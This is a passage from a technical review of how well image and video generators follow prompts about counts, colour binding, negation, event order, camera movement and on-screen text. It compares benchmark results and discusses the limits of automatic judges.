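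NUMINA lengthens generation on the smallest model from 292 to 431 seconds, or 355 with a method that reuses earlier computation. Making five clips with different seeds and keeping the best takes much more computation and reached only 45.5 per cent accuracy. NUMINA does not use Grounding DINO to correct counts. When Sun and colleagues used it to find the objects, accuracy was 47.5 per cent, lower than with the attention maps, so using the same detector for correction and scoring gave no advantage here.

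### Comparing the methods

| Method | Generator | Requests tested | Right number, before → after | Counted by | Same counter used for correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountSteer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1–4 | 50% → 54% | LLaVA-OneVision | No |
| NUMINA | Wan2.1, smallest | 1–8 | 42% → 50% of counts, frame by frame | Grounding DINO | No |
| CountGen | SDXL | 2–10 | 26% → 54% | People | No |
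| CountDiffusion | SDXL | 2–10 | 34% → 59% | Grounded SAM | Yes |
| ABACUS | UniLIP-3B | 2–10 | 39% → 77% | People | No (its own reading half gave the rewards) |
| Count-aware noise | FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | 1–50 | 20% → 85% | CountGD | No (boxes supplied) |

The percentages in the last column cannot be used to rank the methods, because the generators, prompts and counters differ. Plain SDXL scores 26 per cent on CoCoCount when people count the objects and 34 when Grounded SAM does. CountGen is the best common point of comparison, because three groups report a score for it on CoCoCount: 54 per cent when people count, 51 with Grounded SAM and 50 with YOLOv9. CountDiffusion scores 8 points higher than CountGen, which on 200 prompts is at most weak evidence that it is better. ABACUS scores more than 20 points higher than CountGen whether people or YOLOv9 count, although it also starts from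 a different generator.

Most of these tests measure image quality or the match to the prompt and are less informative about variety, but the methods' designs give some idea of it. CountGen and CountDiffusion start from whatever layout the noise produced, so a new seed still gives a new arrangement. With supplied boxes, a new seed changes how the objects look but not where they are. ABACUS tends to keep the centre of every object visible because its counter relies on those centres, and this probably rules out some natural-looking heaps and crowds.

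### Why a layout works better than a number above ten

The training experiments suggested that a denoiser can follow a list of locations region by region, but a total doesn't specify what belongs in any one region. Boxes replace "twenty" with twenty local instructions, so the counting happens outside the generator, in a program that can list twenty boxes without error.

Methods that correct a preview also change particular regions, but they first have to find the objects already in the preview. When there are thirty objects, they are small and close together, their attention maps overlap, and detectors miss many of them. Supplying a layout removes the need to find them.

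A grid suits eggs in a carton, but thirty sheep on a hillside need an irregular arrangement, and a person or a program has to invent one that fits the scene. The pictures that Yue and Vance made from planted grids also scored lower on PickScore, which predicts which images people will prefer.

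## Colours, positions and prompts with many parts

Boxes specify how many objects to draw and where, but not which colour belongs to which object. A generator can put a cube and a sphere in the right places and still swap their colours. This has become rare with only one or two objects. When a prompt asks for three kinds of object, each with its own number, colour and position, even the best generators tested get something wrong in most pictures.

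### How a colour reaches the wrong object

Because attention weights are soft, a patch can take in a colour meant for another object. Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere", and a patch in the middle of the cube gives "cube" a weight of 0.5 and "red" and "blue" 0.2 each. The patch then takes in as much blue as red. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) calls this leakage and attributes it to the lack of any rule keeping attention local or exclusive to one object.

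The overlap can be put into a number. Let A(u) be the attention that position u pays to an attribute word a, and let M(u) be close to 1 inside object e and close to 0 elsewhere. The share of the word's attention that falls on the object is

s(a, e) = Σᵤ A(u)·M(u) / Σᵤ A(u)

For "red", the share should be near 1 on the cube and near 0 on the sphere. If it is about one half on each, both objects receive red.

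In an experiment reported in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a generator reconstructed a picture of two objects from noise, using a prompt that gave one of them a certain property. The property appeared on the other object, and removing the word for it from the prompt removed the distortion. Newer designs have the problem too. According to *AnchorDiff* (2026), the attention maps of diffusion transformers still spill onto objects that look alike, although the attention among image patches separates such objects better.

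The text encoder can make things worse. CLIP's training does little to teach it numbers or which colour goes with which shape, because the words alone usually identify the right picture. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), notes that CLIP-like models recognise objects well but handle relations between them poorly. Newer generators read the prompt with a language model, which should preserve more of the sentence's structure, but Qwen-Image, which has such an encoder, still gets about two in five positions wrong in the human judgments below.

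### Steering the attention

Attend-and-Excite, an early remedy from 2023, finds the object word that patches attend to least during denoising and adjusts the latent image until some patches attend to that word more. This helps when a generator leaves an object out. It does much less for swapped colours, because it strengthens attention without ensuring that only the right object's patches attend to "red".

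*CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by making objects compete for each attribute. A parser first works out which attribute belongs to which object and how the objects should relate. For each attribute, the method then computes the share s on every object and reduces this loss:

L = −log( exp(s(a, e)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(a, eₖ)/τ) )

Here e is the correct object, the sum runs over all the objects in the prompt, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. If the attention to "red" is split equally between two objects, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, however strongly the patches attend to the word, and it falls only if that attention shifts to the cube.

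CoBind also changes what it corrects as denoising goes on. In roughly the first 30 per cent of the steps it corrects the layout. For "left of", it moves the centre of one object's attention until it lies far enough to the left of the other's. It corrects attributes in the next 40 per cent and leaves the remaining steps alone so that the generator can fill in detail. This order makes sense because composition settles early.

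Whether the method works is unknown. Chen and colleagues print tables in which the average score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a compositional benchmark rises from 0.325 to 0.453. But they also write that exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", and they discuss what different results would mean, so the tables are not evidence of an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble telling apart the two dogs in "a red dog and a blue dog", because both share one kind of attention map.

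*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, by intervening in 300 of its 1,368 attention heads during the first half of the generation steps. Without any correction, FLUX.1-dev scores 0.79 on colours, 0.50 on shapes and 0.64 on textures in the study's automatic benchmark, so it seems to get shapes wrong much more often than colours.

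### What people found in many-part prompts

The best image generators now get most simple pairings right. Prompts in the older GenEval benchmark call for one or two objects, a colour for each, a position, or up to four of one object. When Kamath and colleagues had people judge the pictures, the four best models scored between 94.8 and 96.7 per cent with rewritten prompts.

Their successor, GenEval 2, builds harder prompts from equally simple parts. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten atoms. A prompt names up to three kinds of object from a list of 40, and may give each one a number from two to seven and a colour, material or pattern. Six positions, such as "behind", and three verbs, such as "chasing", connect the objects. The parts are combined at random, so a prompt can ask for a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. This makes the test harder than most everyday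 requests, but it also prevents a generator from relying on which things usually appear together.

Annotators checked each atom separately for half of the prompts. The table gives the share they accepted in each category for the original prompts.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 88% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 44% |
| Bagel | 93% | 76% | 56% | 51% | 58% |
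| Qwen-Image | 99% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99% | 91% | 70% | 70% | 87% |

The two strongest models almost never leave out an object. They are weakest on counts and positions, and many of their remaining attribute errors put a colour or material on the wrong object. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering in FLUX.1-dev with 411 prompts that were more natural. An automatic judge gave the model 90 out of 100 for attributes, 67 for actions and 54 for positions.

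Generators get a much smaller share of whole prompts right than of individual atoms. The best result came from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, which got 85.3 per cent of atoms right but only 35.8 per cent of whole prompts. On the original prompts with ten atoms, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 4 per cent right, Qwen-Image and Bagel each got 2 per cent, and FLUX.1-dev got none.

### Compounding or interference

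Some of that gap arises because every atom in a prompt must succeed. If each atom succeeds with probability 0.853, independently of the others, a three-atom prompt succeeds 62 per cent of the time (0.853³) and a ten-atom prompt 20 per cent (0.853¹⁰). The average over the eight lengths from three to ten atoms is 38 per cent, close to the 35.8 per cent that people found.

Vatsa and colleagues claim that there is more to it. In their account, demands interfere with each other, so a prompt that combines counting, position and negation fails more often than the separate failure rates imply. They measure this with the ratio

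ρ = F / (F_count · F_position · F_negation)

where F is the chance that the whole prompt succeeds and the other terms are the chances for each demand alone. A ratio of 1 means independence and a lower one means interference. Their example has three demands that each succeed 70 per cent of the time. Independence would give 34 per cent, and they put the actual figure at about 20, for a ρ of 0.58. That figure belongs to an illustrative scenario, not a measurement.

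GenEval 2 allows a rough test. The last column of this table applies the calculation above to each model's own atom accuracy.

| Model | Prompts | Atoms right | Prompts right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | original | 67.0% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | rewritten | 80.4% | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Bagel | original | 71.7% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| Bagel | rewritten | 76.8% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
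| Qwen-Image | original | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen-Image | rewritten | 85.3% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | original | 84.4% | 31.0% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | rewritten | 84.4% | 32.3% | 35.8% |

Each whole-prompt score comes from 400 pictures, so chance alone can move it by four or five points, and most of the differences are no larger than that. FLUX.1-dev does better on the original prompts than it would if its errors were independent, probably because they tend to fall in the same pictures. A model that got everything right in half of its pictures and everything wrong in the other half would get 50 per cent of atoms and 50 per cent of whole prompts right, however long the prompts were.

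The overall averages do not show how far the models fall short on the longest prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image matches the calculation up to six atoms, where the expected and actual success rates are both 36 per cent. From seven to ten atoms, its expected average is 24 per cent but its actual average is 13.5 per cent. Qwen-Image averages 9 per cent on those prompts, against an expected 19 per cent. A different mix of atoms does not explain the shortfall. The ten-atom prompt about purple flamingos, a green sheep and metal croissants has two numbers, three attributes, three objects, a verb and a position. Multiplying Gemini's success rates for those categories gives 22 per cent, but it achieved only 4 per cent on ten-atom prompts.

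The strongest models therefore seem to show some interference once a scene holds three kinds of object. The test cannot capture all of it, because the atom accuracies come from the same many-part prompts. If a crowded prompt makes every atom harder to get right, the figure of 85.3 per cent already includes that effect. A proper test needs success rates for each demand measured on its own.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) scores prompts with a single statement about a colour, material or relation, and also prompts that combine up to four such statements. Its results can therefore be used to estimate whether the statements interfere with one another. If they did not, multiplying the single-statement scores would predict how often a combined prompt succeeds. For the nine models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, this predicts that 42 per cent of pictures with two positive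 statements should be right, and 39 per cent were (a ratio of 0.92). With one positive and one negated statement, the prediction is 27 per cent and the result 22 (0.80). With two positive and two negated statements, it is 7.4 per cent against 5.4 (0.73). The true ratios are probably a little lower, because the scores average over easy and hard categories, and squaring an average understates what independence would predict. The statements do interfere, and more so as their number grows, especially when some are negated. But in these tests, most of the drop in accuracy on combined prompts is what the single-statement error rates would produce without interference.

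### Rewriting and repairing

Kamath and colleagues also had GPT-4o expand each prompt into a detailed description of up to about 110 words. Whole-prompt accuracy rose for every model they tried it on. FLUX.1-dev gained the most, rising from 15.3 to 29.5 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gained about one point. By contrast, Guo and colleagues' rewordings lowered accuracy on counts alone.

The difference probably lies in the wording. The generator has to work out a sum or a product, whereas a rewrite by GPT-4o describes each object in its own sentences, with its colour and material next to its name. This gives the denoiser fewer chances to attach a word to the wrong object. In one sample rewrite, a teddy bear gets three sentences before the dog appears "to the right of the teddy bear". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image may gain so little because it already handles such prompts well, or because it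 does similar rewriting itself.

The newest systems still benefit from prompt rewriting when the prompt requires reasoning. *GenOlympiad* (2026) collects very hard tasks, including pictures that depend on a calculation or contradict common sense. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. Rewriting with a smaller model, PromptEnhancer-32B, gave almost no improvement. The gains were large for calculation and for text in the picture, and very small for spatial and three-dimensional tasks. That pattern makes sense, because a language model can do a calculation before the drawing starts but can't position the objects.

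Checking the picture after drawing it can help further. *EPIC* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check each part of the prompt against the picture and correct mistakes, with up to 32 runs of the image model. On 240 GenEval 2 prompts, the automatic judge passed 35.7 per cent of the pictures FLUX.2 [klein] made on its own and 65.9 per cent of those made with EPIC. The share of individual parts drawn correctly rose less, from 79.5 to 88.9 per cent, but a picture passes only if every part is correct, so a few more correct parts can raise the pass rate a lot. The judge was Qwen3-VL-32B, which EPIC also uses to guide corrections in a companion test, so some of the gain may come from satisfying the judge and not the prompt. Running the image model many times for one picture also costs the user more.

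### Negation

Image generators often include objects that the prompt excludes, such as a lamp when the prompt is "a desk without a lamp". Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so nearly all training captions containing the word "lamp" came with pictures of lamps. A denoiser can reduce its loss by learning that link, even if "without" has little effect on its output.

Elfatairy and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate trouble with negation from ordinary difficulty. Each prompt has up to two positive and two negated statements, and every named object has to appear, so a generator cannot satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench. Detectors and other specialised networks check each requirement, and they agreed with human majority verdicts on 600 pictures about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Eleven models drew four pictures for each of 4,800 prompts.

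Negation lowered success most for colours. Averaged over the models, prompts that asked for a colour succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time, and prompts that ruled one out succeeded only 31.3 per cent of the time. Given the prompt "a non-red cup", a generator that ignored "non-red" would often pass, because a cup can have many other colours. The low success rate therefore suggests that the word "red" makes the cup red whatever precedes it. Over all categories, the output showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden in 41.5 per cent of the failed statements.

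The effect was smaller for other properties. Scores fell 17 points when the prompt ruled out a material and about 15 points when it ruled out a direction such as "left of". Negated prompts scored slightly higher on depth, but more than half of the negated depth statements that passed did so only because the checker could not determine which object was in front, which counts as obeying "not in front of".

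A model that is good at drawing what a prompt asks for can still be bad at leaving things out. FLUX.2 [dev] had the best score on single positive statements, 76.3 per cent, but scored 42.6 per cent on single negated ones. Janus-Pro-7B had a mediocre 55.2 per cent on positive statements but the best score on negated ones, 54.8 per cent. No model got more than 8.4 per cent of the four-statement prompts right.

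Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared pairs of pictures. One prompt of each pair mentions a thing or property and the other rules it out, and where the generator allows it both pictures start from the same seed. Their measure is

NSI = R⁺ − R⁻

where R⁺ is how strongly automatic judges see the thing in the picture that should have it, and R⁻ how strongly they see it in the picture that should not. A perfect generator would score 1. The three open models, among them FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image-2512, scored at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached about 0.09. On the same 1,200 pairs of prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the open models averaged 0.027. Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

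The scores are low partly because CLIP, one of the three networks that produce them, hardly reacted to whether the thing named in the prompt was present, which would pull even a good generator's score towards zero. People counted successes in 6.2 per cent of the cases they checked, against the networks' 0.5 per cent. But when prompts said to leave something out, people still saw it in 87 per cent of the pictures from FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image-2512. The commercial models' lead and the general failure are therefore both believable, though the exact scores mean little. Gautam and colleagues also found that models almost never do the reverse, drawing the thing only when told to leave it out.

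Image generators have improved at attributes and counting, but not at negation. Qiao and colleagues ran several generators on GenAI-Bench, an older benchmark with a negation category. From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Infinity-8B, a recent autoregressive model, the score for attributes rose from 0.68 to 0.92 and the score for counting from 0.61 to 0.81. The score for negation was 0.49 for both models.

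A different text encoder has not helped much either. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a version of CLIP trained to understand negation, overall accuracy rose from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent. The two runs used different guidance strengths, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the denoiser has to learn how to handle "not".

Many programs offer a separate box for unwanted things, called a negative prompt. It replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

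v = v(unwanted) + w·(v(prompt) − v(unwanted))

With w above 1, the sampler moves away from whatever the word "lamp" would produce, so the method doesn't depend on the model interpreting "without" correctly. The lamp may still appear, and the method works less well for prompts like "a red cup and a non-red plate", where red has to be kept on the cup but avoided on the plate.

### Long descriptions and commercial systems

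People who use these systems for work often write a paragraph of description rather than a list of random objects. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) took written descriptions of about 7,000 real photographs and used a language model to pick the 48 that seemed hardest to draw. GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a list of weighted criteria for each picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was used to check which of them the picture met. Pictures lost points for errors unrelated to the prompt, such as a fused hand.

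Gemini 3 Pro Image, the model behind Nano Banana Pro, scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 scored 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 scored 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 63.3. The top two missed an average of half a requirement per picture, out of four to eight. Their most common mistake was a wrong count, followed by a wrong position for Gemini 3 Pro Image and a missing element for FLUX.2. Putting colours or materials on the wrong object was not a leading error for any of the four models. Garbled lettering was the most frequent unprompted error for all of them, and Ideogram 3.0 also left out requested elements 24 times.

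One prompt describes four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8 at a swimming competition. FLUX.2 drew all four boys and the right numbers. Gemini 3 Pro Image drew four boys but garbled the numbers and added extra swimmers. Hunyuan 3.0 drew three boys on blocks marked "5/4", "2/5" and "8/6", with splashes in the water although no one had jumped.

The ranking of the two leaders means little. They are 2.5 points apart on 48 prompts, with one picture per prompt, the scoring model comes from the same family as the winner, and no person checked the scores. The gap to the other two systems is much larger and probably real. The high scores don't contradict GenEval 2, because descriptions of real photographs combine things that normally occur together, and the weighted score gives partial credit.

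*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compared simple template prompts with 250 human-written ones, some with metaphors and crowded scenes. All six commercial models tested, from the generation of GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4, scored lower on the human-written prompts. GPT-Image-1 had the steepest drop, from 0.48 to 0.29 on average, and its score for colours almost halved. Shapes were the weakest attribute for every model on the simple prompts, as they were for FLUX.1-dev. But the automatic scores agreed only weakly with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.22, so the ranking of the six models is not very reliable.

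## Instructions that unfold over time in video

A single picture can show whether four boys are standing on the right starting blocks. A video prompt can also specify that the boys dive one after another while the camera rises and the scoreboard stays readable. Every frame may then look right even if the clip is wrong because a boy dived too early, the wrong boy dived, or nobody dived.

Two benchmarks measured how often this happens. *T2V-CompBench* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 generators on seven skills, with 200 prompts for each skill, though one generator was tested on only one skill. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four stronger generators on 18 skills, with about 70 prompts for each. The table gives the VBench-2.0 scores for skills that involve time.

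| The prompt asks for | Sora | Kling 1.6 | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actions in a set order | 15% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| An object that changes colour, size or texture | 8% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| An object that moves to a new position | 20% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Two people interacting | 59% | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| A particular camera movement | 27% | 62% | 34% | 33% |
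| A story with several stages | 12% | 12% | 10% | 12% |

Newer systems follow such prompts better. In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance Seed's report on its own video generator, evaluators rated clips from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the prompt.

| Prompt type | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several instructions at once | 2.40 | 2.14 | 3.14 | 2.57 | 3.71 |
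| Features matched to several characters | 2.17 | 3.00 | 3.14 | 2.43 | 3.86 |
| Advanced camera movement | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.77 | 3.46 |
| Combined shots | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 3.29 |
| Short on-screen text | 2.17 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 3.57 |

ByteDance ran this test itself. The decimals suggest that each figure averages only about 7 to 14 clips, so small differences between figures mean nothing. The overall improvement from Seedance 1.5 to Seedance 2.0 is more reliable. Evaluators scored 54 per cent of Seedance 1.5's clips at 3 or higher for prompt following, compared with 85 per cent of Seedance 2.0's.

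### Actions in the right order

A typical T2V-CompBench prompt describes a dog running through a field while a cat climbs a tree. Generators often show both animals running, or leave one out. A vision-language model grades each animal's action separately from six frames arranged in a grid. Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.87 out of 1, and PixVerse-V3 scored highest. To check the order of events, VBench-2.0 uses one model to describe the clip and a second to compare that description with the prompt.

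Khare, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation*, use a stricter test. They write each requirement as a logical formula. One prompt wants a drone in view throughout and either a flare or a stranded hiker in the second half:

G[0, 1] drone ∧ F[0.5, 1] (flare ∨ hiker)

G means "always", F means "at some point", and the brackets give the part of the clip, from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). A vision-language model checks 21 frames for each item, and a program works out whether the formula holds.

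Five open generators each satisfied between 8.6 and 35.9 per cent of 220 prompts of this kind. Wan 2.2 A14B, the largest model in the test, did best. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because a judge that misreads one frame in a hundred would wrongly fail about a fifth of the clips in which an object stays in view for all 21 frames (0.99²¹ is 0.81). The test includes no commercial system, and there seems to be no comparable published measurement of event order for Veo 3.1, Sora 2 or Seedance 2.5.

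*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the newest models. In one group of scores, which covers whether actions and their timing follow the prompt and make sense, Seedance 2.5 got 83 out of 100, the open model MiniMax H3 got 79 and Wan 2.2 got 54. The ranking is believable, but the highest scores may be inflated. When Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model score physical plausibility directly, it gave full marks 74 per cent of the time and agreed poorly with people.

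### Changes in an object

Some prompts describe an object that changes partway through the video, such as a green leaf that wilts to brown. Generators usually show only one state for the whole clip. *TC-Bench* (2024) reported that changes taking only a few seconds were extremely hard for text-to-video models.

T2V-CompBench tests whether an attribute changes as the prompt describes. It compares the first frame with the starting state and the last frame with the final one, and checks that the frames in between show intermediate states. This was its hardest category, with a best score of 0.07, from Runway's Gen-3, while attributes that only had to stay the same scored up to 0.71. The two scores come from different judging methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but VBench-2.0 also found failures in roughly four of five clips. It evaluates each clip with several questions, such as whether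 a river is blue at first, whether it is brown at the end, and whether its colour changes.

The five open models that Khare and colleagues tested produced a simple change from one state to another in 35 per cent of clips on average, and in 21 per cent when the change had to reverse later.

### Direction of motion

"Sail to the left" is harder to score than it looks, because the camera may move too. If it follows a boat sailing left, the boat stays in the middle of the frame while the shore slides right. T2V-CompBench therefore tracks points on the object and on the background, and subtracts the average movements:

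true motion = motion of object − motion of background

In this example the object's motion is about zero and the background's is to the right, so the difference points left, as it should.

The 22 generators that took this part of the test scored between 0.21 and 0.29, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models hardly understand directions. Many clips contained little movement. The tracking score correlated moderately with human judgments (rank correlation 0.54), while scores from a vision-language model judging the same clips correlated only weakly (0.16). VBench-2.0 tests a related skill with prompts describing, for example, a dog that starts on the left of a sofa and runs to the front of it. Each of the four models it tested succeeded about one time in five.

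### Camera movement

VBench-2.0 tests whether video generators follow prompts for nine kinds of camera movement, including an orbit around the subject. It tracks points across the frames and applies a separate rule for each kind of movement. Kling 1.6 produced the requested movement in 62 per cent of clips, about twice the rate of the other three models tested. Rewriting the prompt made no consistent difference.

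Generators also often move the camera when asked to keep it still. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the amount of training footage in which the camera moves. *FilmFlow* (2026), a system for planning film shots, uses a model trained on expert-labelled camera movements to score how well videos follow camera instructions, but only as a supplement to other measures and a user study.

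In ByteDance's ratings, camera instructions remained among the harder requests even for Seedance 2.0, which scored 3.46 for advanced movement and 3.00 for special shots, compared with 4.00 for emotion and expression.

### Readable text

On-screen text has to be correct, and it has to stay the same while the sign or the camera moves. *T2VTextBench* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten generators on 73 prompts for content such as chat messages, app screens and formulas. Three students rated each clip 0, 0.25 (less than half correct), 0.5 (mostly correct) or 1. Sora had the highest average, 0.37, and Kling got 0.01. When asked for "hello", models wrote "helo" or "lhello". Most models did worst when the text had to move or rotate, somewhat better when it had to change colour or fade, and best when it had to take on a shape such as a waving flag.

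Video generators have become much better at short text since then. In *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026), people found the text accurate in 79 per cent of Sora 2's short marketing videos and 69 per cent of Veo 3.1's.

Video generators still struggle with long text. *VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 300 prompts that ask for text spread over several signs or screens, with a median of about 100 words and symbols per prompt. A vision-language model transcribes each sign or screen where it is clearest. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number requested, capped at 1. Wan 3.0 did best at 0.25, followed by MiniMax H3 at 0.45 and Seedance 2.5 at 0.64. Kling 3.0 scored 0.98, although the vision-language model could read nearly 80 per cent of its text, so most of what it wrote was legible but wrong. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 scored almost the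 same for scene and motion, so a convincing scene is a poor guide to whether its text is correct.

Because VTR-Bench uses the clearest view, it cannot detect flicker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextVBench*, score correctness and stability separately. Both use the similarity of two strings:

sim(u, v) = 1 − (edits needed to turn u into v) / (length of the longer string)

Correctness (S) is the average similarity between the requested text and the text shown in each frame. Stability (T) is the average similarity between the text in one sampled frame and the text in the next. The overall score is 100 · 2ST / (S + T), which is low if either S or T is low. In one clip, a sign meant to read "Bakery Corner" read "Corner" for almost the whole clip, so its correctness was 0.50 and its stability 0.95.

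MiniMax H3 scored 68 overall and Wan 2.2 A14B scored 44. In 78 per cent of Wan 2.2 A14B's clips, the text was more stable than correct. HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored 10, mostly because the text was missing altogether.

### Why time makes control harder

One likely reason is that a single prompt conditions the whole clip. The patches in every frame draw on the same word vectors, and nothing ties the word "then" to a particular stretch of frames. An intervention by Khare and colleagues provides the best evidence for this. During the first 15 steps, they measure how much attention each part of the clip pays to each word, and work out from the formula where that attention should rise or fall. They then run the denoiser once more with the attention shifted accordingly, and add the difference to the ordinary guided prediction:

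v = v(guided) + μ·(v(shifted) − v(prompt))

where μ sets the strength. Success on two-state changes rose from 35 to 71 per cent, averaged over the five models. The weights had not changed, so the generators could evidently draw both states and lacked a schedule for them. Strengthening the whole prompt does not supply one. On 25 prompts, doubling the ordinary guidance gave 24 and 20 per cent for two Wan models, against 32 and 36 per cent with the shifted attention.

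A schedule helped little when three things had to enter one after another, or when one object had to replace another after the two briefly appeared together. In these cases, the method raised the success rate by only about two points, to around 10 per cent.

Another explanation, which Zheng and colleagues suggest for stories, is that clips are too short, since most generators produce a single shot of under ten seconds. Their own scores give this little support. Kling 1.6 and CogVideoX-1.5 made ten-second clips and the other two models made five-second ones, yet all four scored 10 to 12 per cent on stories. The models differ in other ways, so the explanation remains possible but unproven.

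Zheng and colleagues also suspect that training captions rarely describe how an object's colour or position changes. The evidence for this is indirect. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) estimates that at most 0.91 per cent of the examples in one large video data set depend on the direction of motion, but that set is for training models to answer questions about videos, not to generate them. *MEV* (2026) shows Wan 2.1 mixing up the order of actions even when the prompt contains "then". A version trained on captions that mark where each event begins and ends kept the order better in the example shown. In T2V-CompBench, a model trained on time-lapse videos scored 0.015 on changing attributes, compared with 0.010 for the model it was built from. Suitable training footage therefore seems to help, but it did not solve the problem there.

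### First frames, schedules and paths

Users can get more control by supplying something besides text. A first frame is the easiest addition, and it helps most with whatever is visible in it. When Huang and colleagues gave MiniMax H3 an opening image with the text already drawn, its word error rate fell from 0.45 to about 0.33. The rate fell to 0.30 when an automated agent also refined the image, planned the motion and chose among several clips. In TextVBench, the average score for preserving text from a reference image fell from 77 with up to five pieces of text to 35 with more than fifteen.

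A first frame helps a video model match the prompt's description, but does much less for actions and timing. Chen and colleagues generated each of their 600 scenes with and without one. With the frame, the score for following the description rose for all six models, from 65 to 85 for Wan 2.1 and from 92 to 97 for Seedance 2.5. The score for actions and timing changed by less than four points in either direction for five models and fell sharply for the sixth. The frame also fixes the opening composition, so a new seed can vary only what follows.

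A schedule like Khare and colleagues' addresses timing directly, but a person or a language model has to write the formula. Generation takes 1.5 to 3.5 times as long, and the method needs access to the model's attention, which commercial services don't offer.

Layouts and paths control where things go. In T2V-CompBench, giving one older generator a layout planned by a language model raised its score for positions from 0.41 to 0.54 but hardly changed its score for direction of motion (0.241 to 0.246). Seedance 2.0 accepts up to three reference clips, so a user can supply footage of the movement it should imitate, if suitable footage exists.

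A camera path gives the camera's position and angle at each moment, which leaves far less to interpretation than "a slow, tense approach". Few people can write one by hand, so *ShotVerse* (2026) has one model interpret the text and plan the path, and a generator follow it. It scores the two steps separately and together. Because a generator can follow a path precisely and still show a movement that doesn't suit the scene, *ShotVerse* also has people and a vision-language model rate whether the movement fits.

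## Automatic judges and why their scores go out of date

People rated some of the pictures and clips described so far, but most of the scores came from automatic judges, which make mistakes. These mistakes often differ from one generator to another, so they can distort comparisons. A judge that agreed well with people in 2023 can score a 2025 generator 18 points too low and rank it below weaker ones.

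### A detector with fixed rules

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes a judge that combines an object detector with a few rules. The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on COCO, a set of labelled everyday photographs covering 80 kinds of object. For the prompt "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", it outlines each object it recognises and gives each outline a confidence score. The judge keeps the objects that score above 0.3 and fails the picture if no bus or no microwave remains. It then crops the picture to each object, paints the background grey, and uses CLIP to compare the crop with "a photo of a green bus", "a photo of a red bus" and so on through a fixed list of colours. The picture passes only if green is the best match for the bus and purple for the microwave.

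For counting prompts, the number of boxes the detector draws has to equal the requested count. The confidence threshold for these prompts is 0.9, because the detector draws many doubtful boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind. Raising the threshold increased the judge's agreement with people from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which is interpreted like Fleiss' kappa. For positions, the judge compares the centres of two boxes, with a margin that grows with their size. Each picture passes or fails, and the overall score is the average of the pass rates for six categories.

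Ghosh and colleagues tested the judge on 1,200 pictures, each labelled by five annotators. It agreed with people 83 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. It had trouble with objects with holes, overlapping objects and clip art. It is also limited by the detector's vocabulary, so it can count people but not fingers.

### Questions to a vision-language model

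VQAScore replaces the detector and the rules with a single question. A vision-language model receives the picture, is asked whether it shows the prompt, and has to answer yes or no. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes":

score = P("Yes" | picture, question)

A probability reflects the judge's uncertainty, which a yes-or-no answer would hide, but it does not show which part of a long prompt the generator got wrong.

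TIFA asks about the parts separately. A language model turns the prompt into N questions with known answers aᵢ, a vision-language model answers each from the picture (âᵢ), and the score is the share it gets right:

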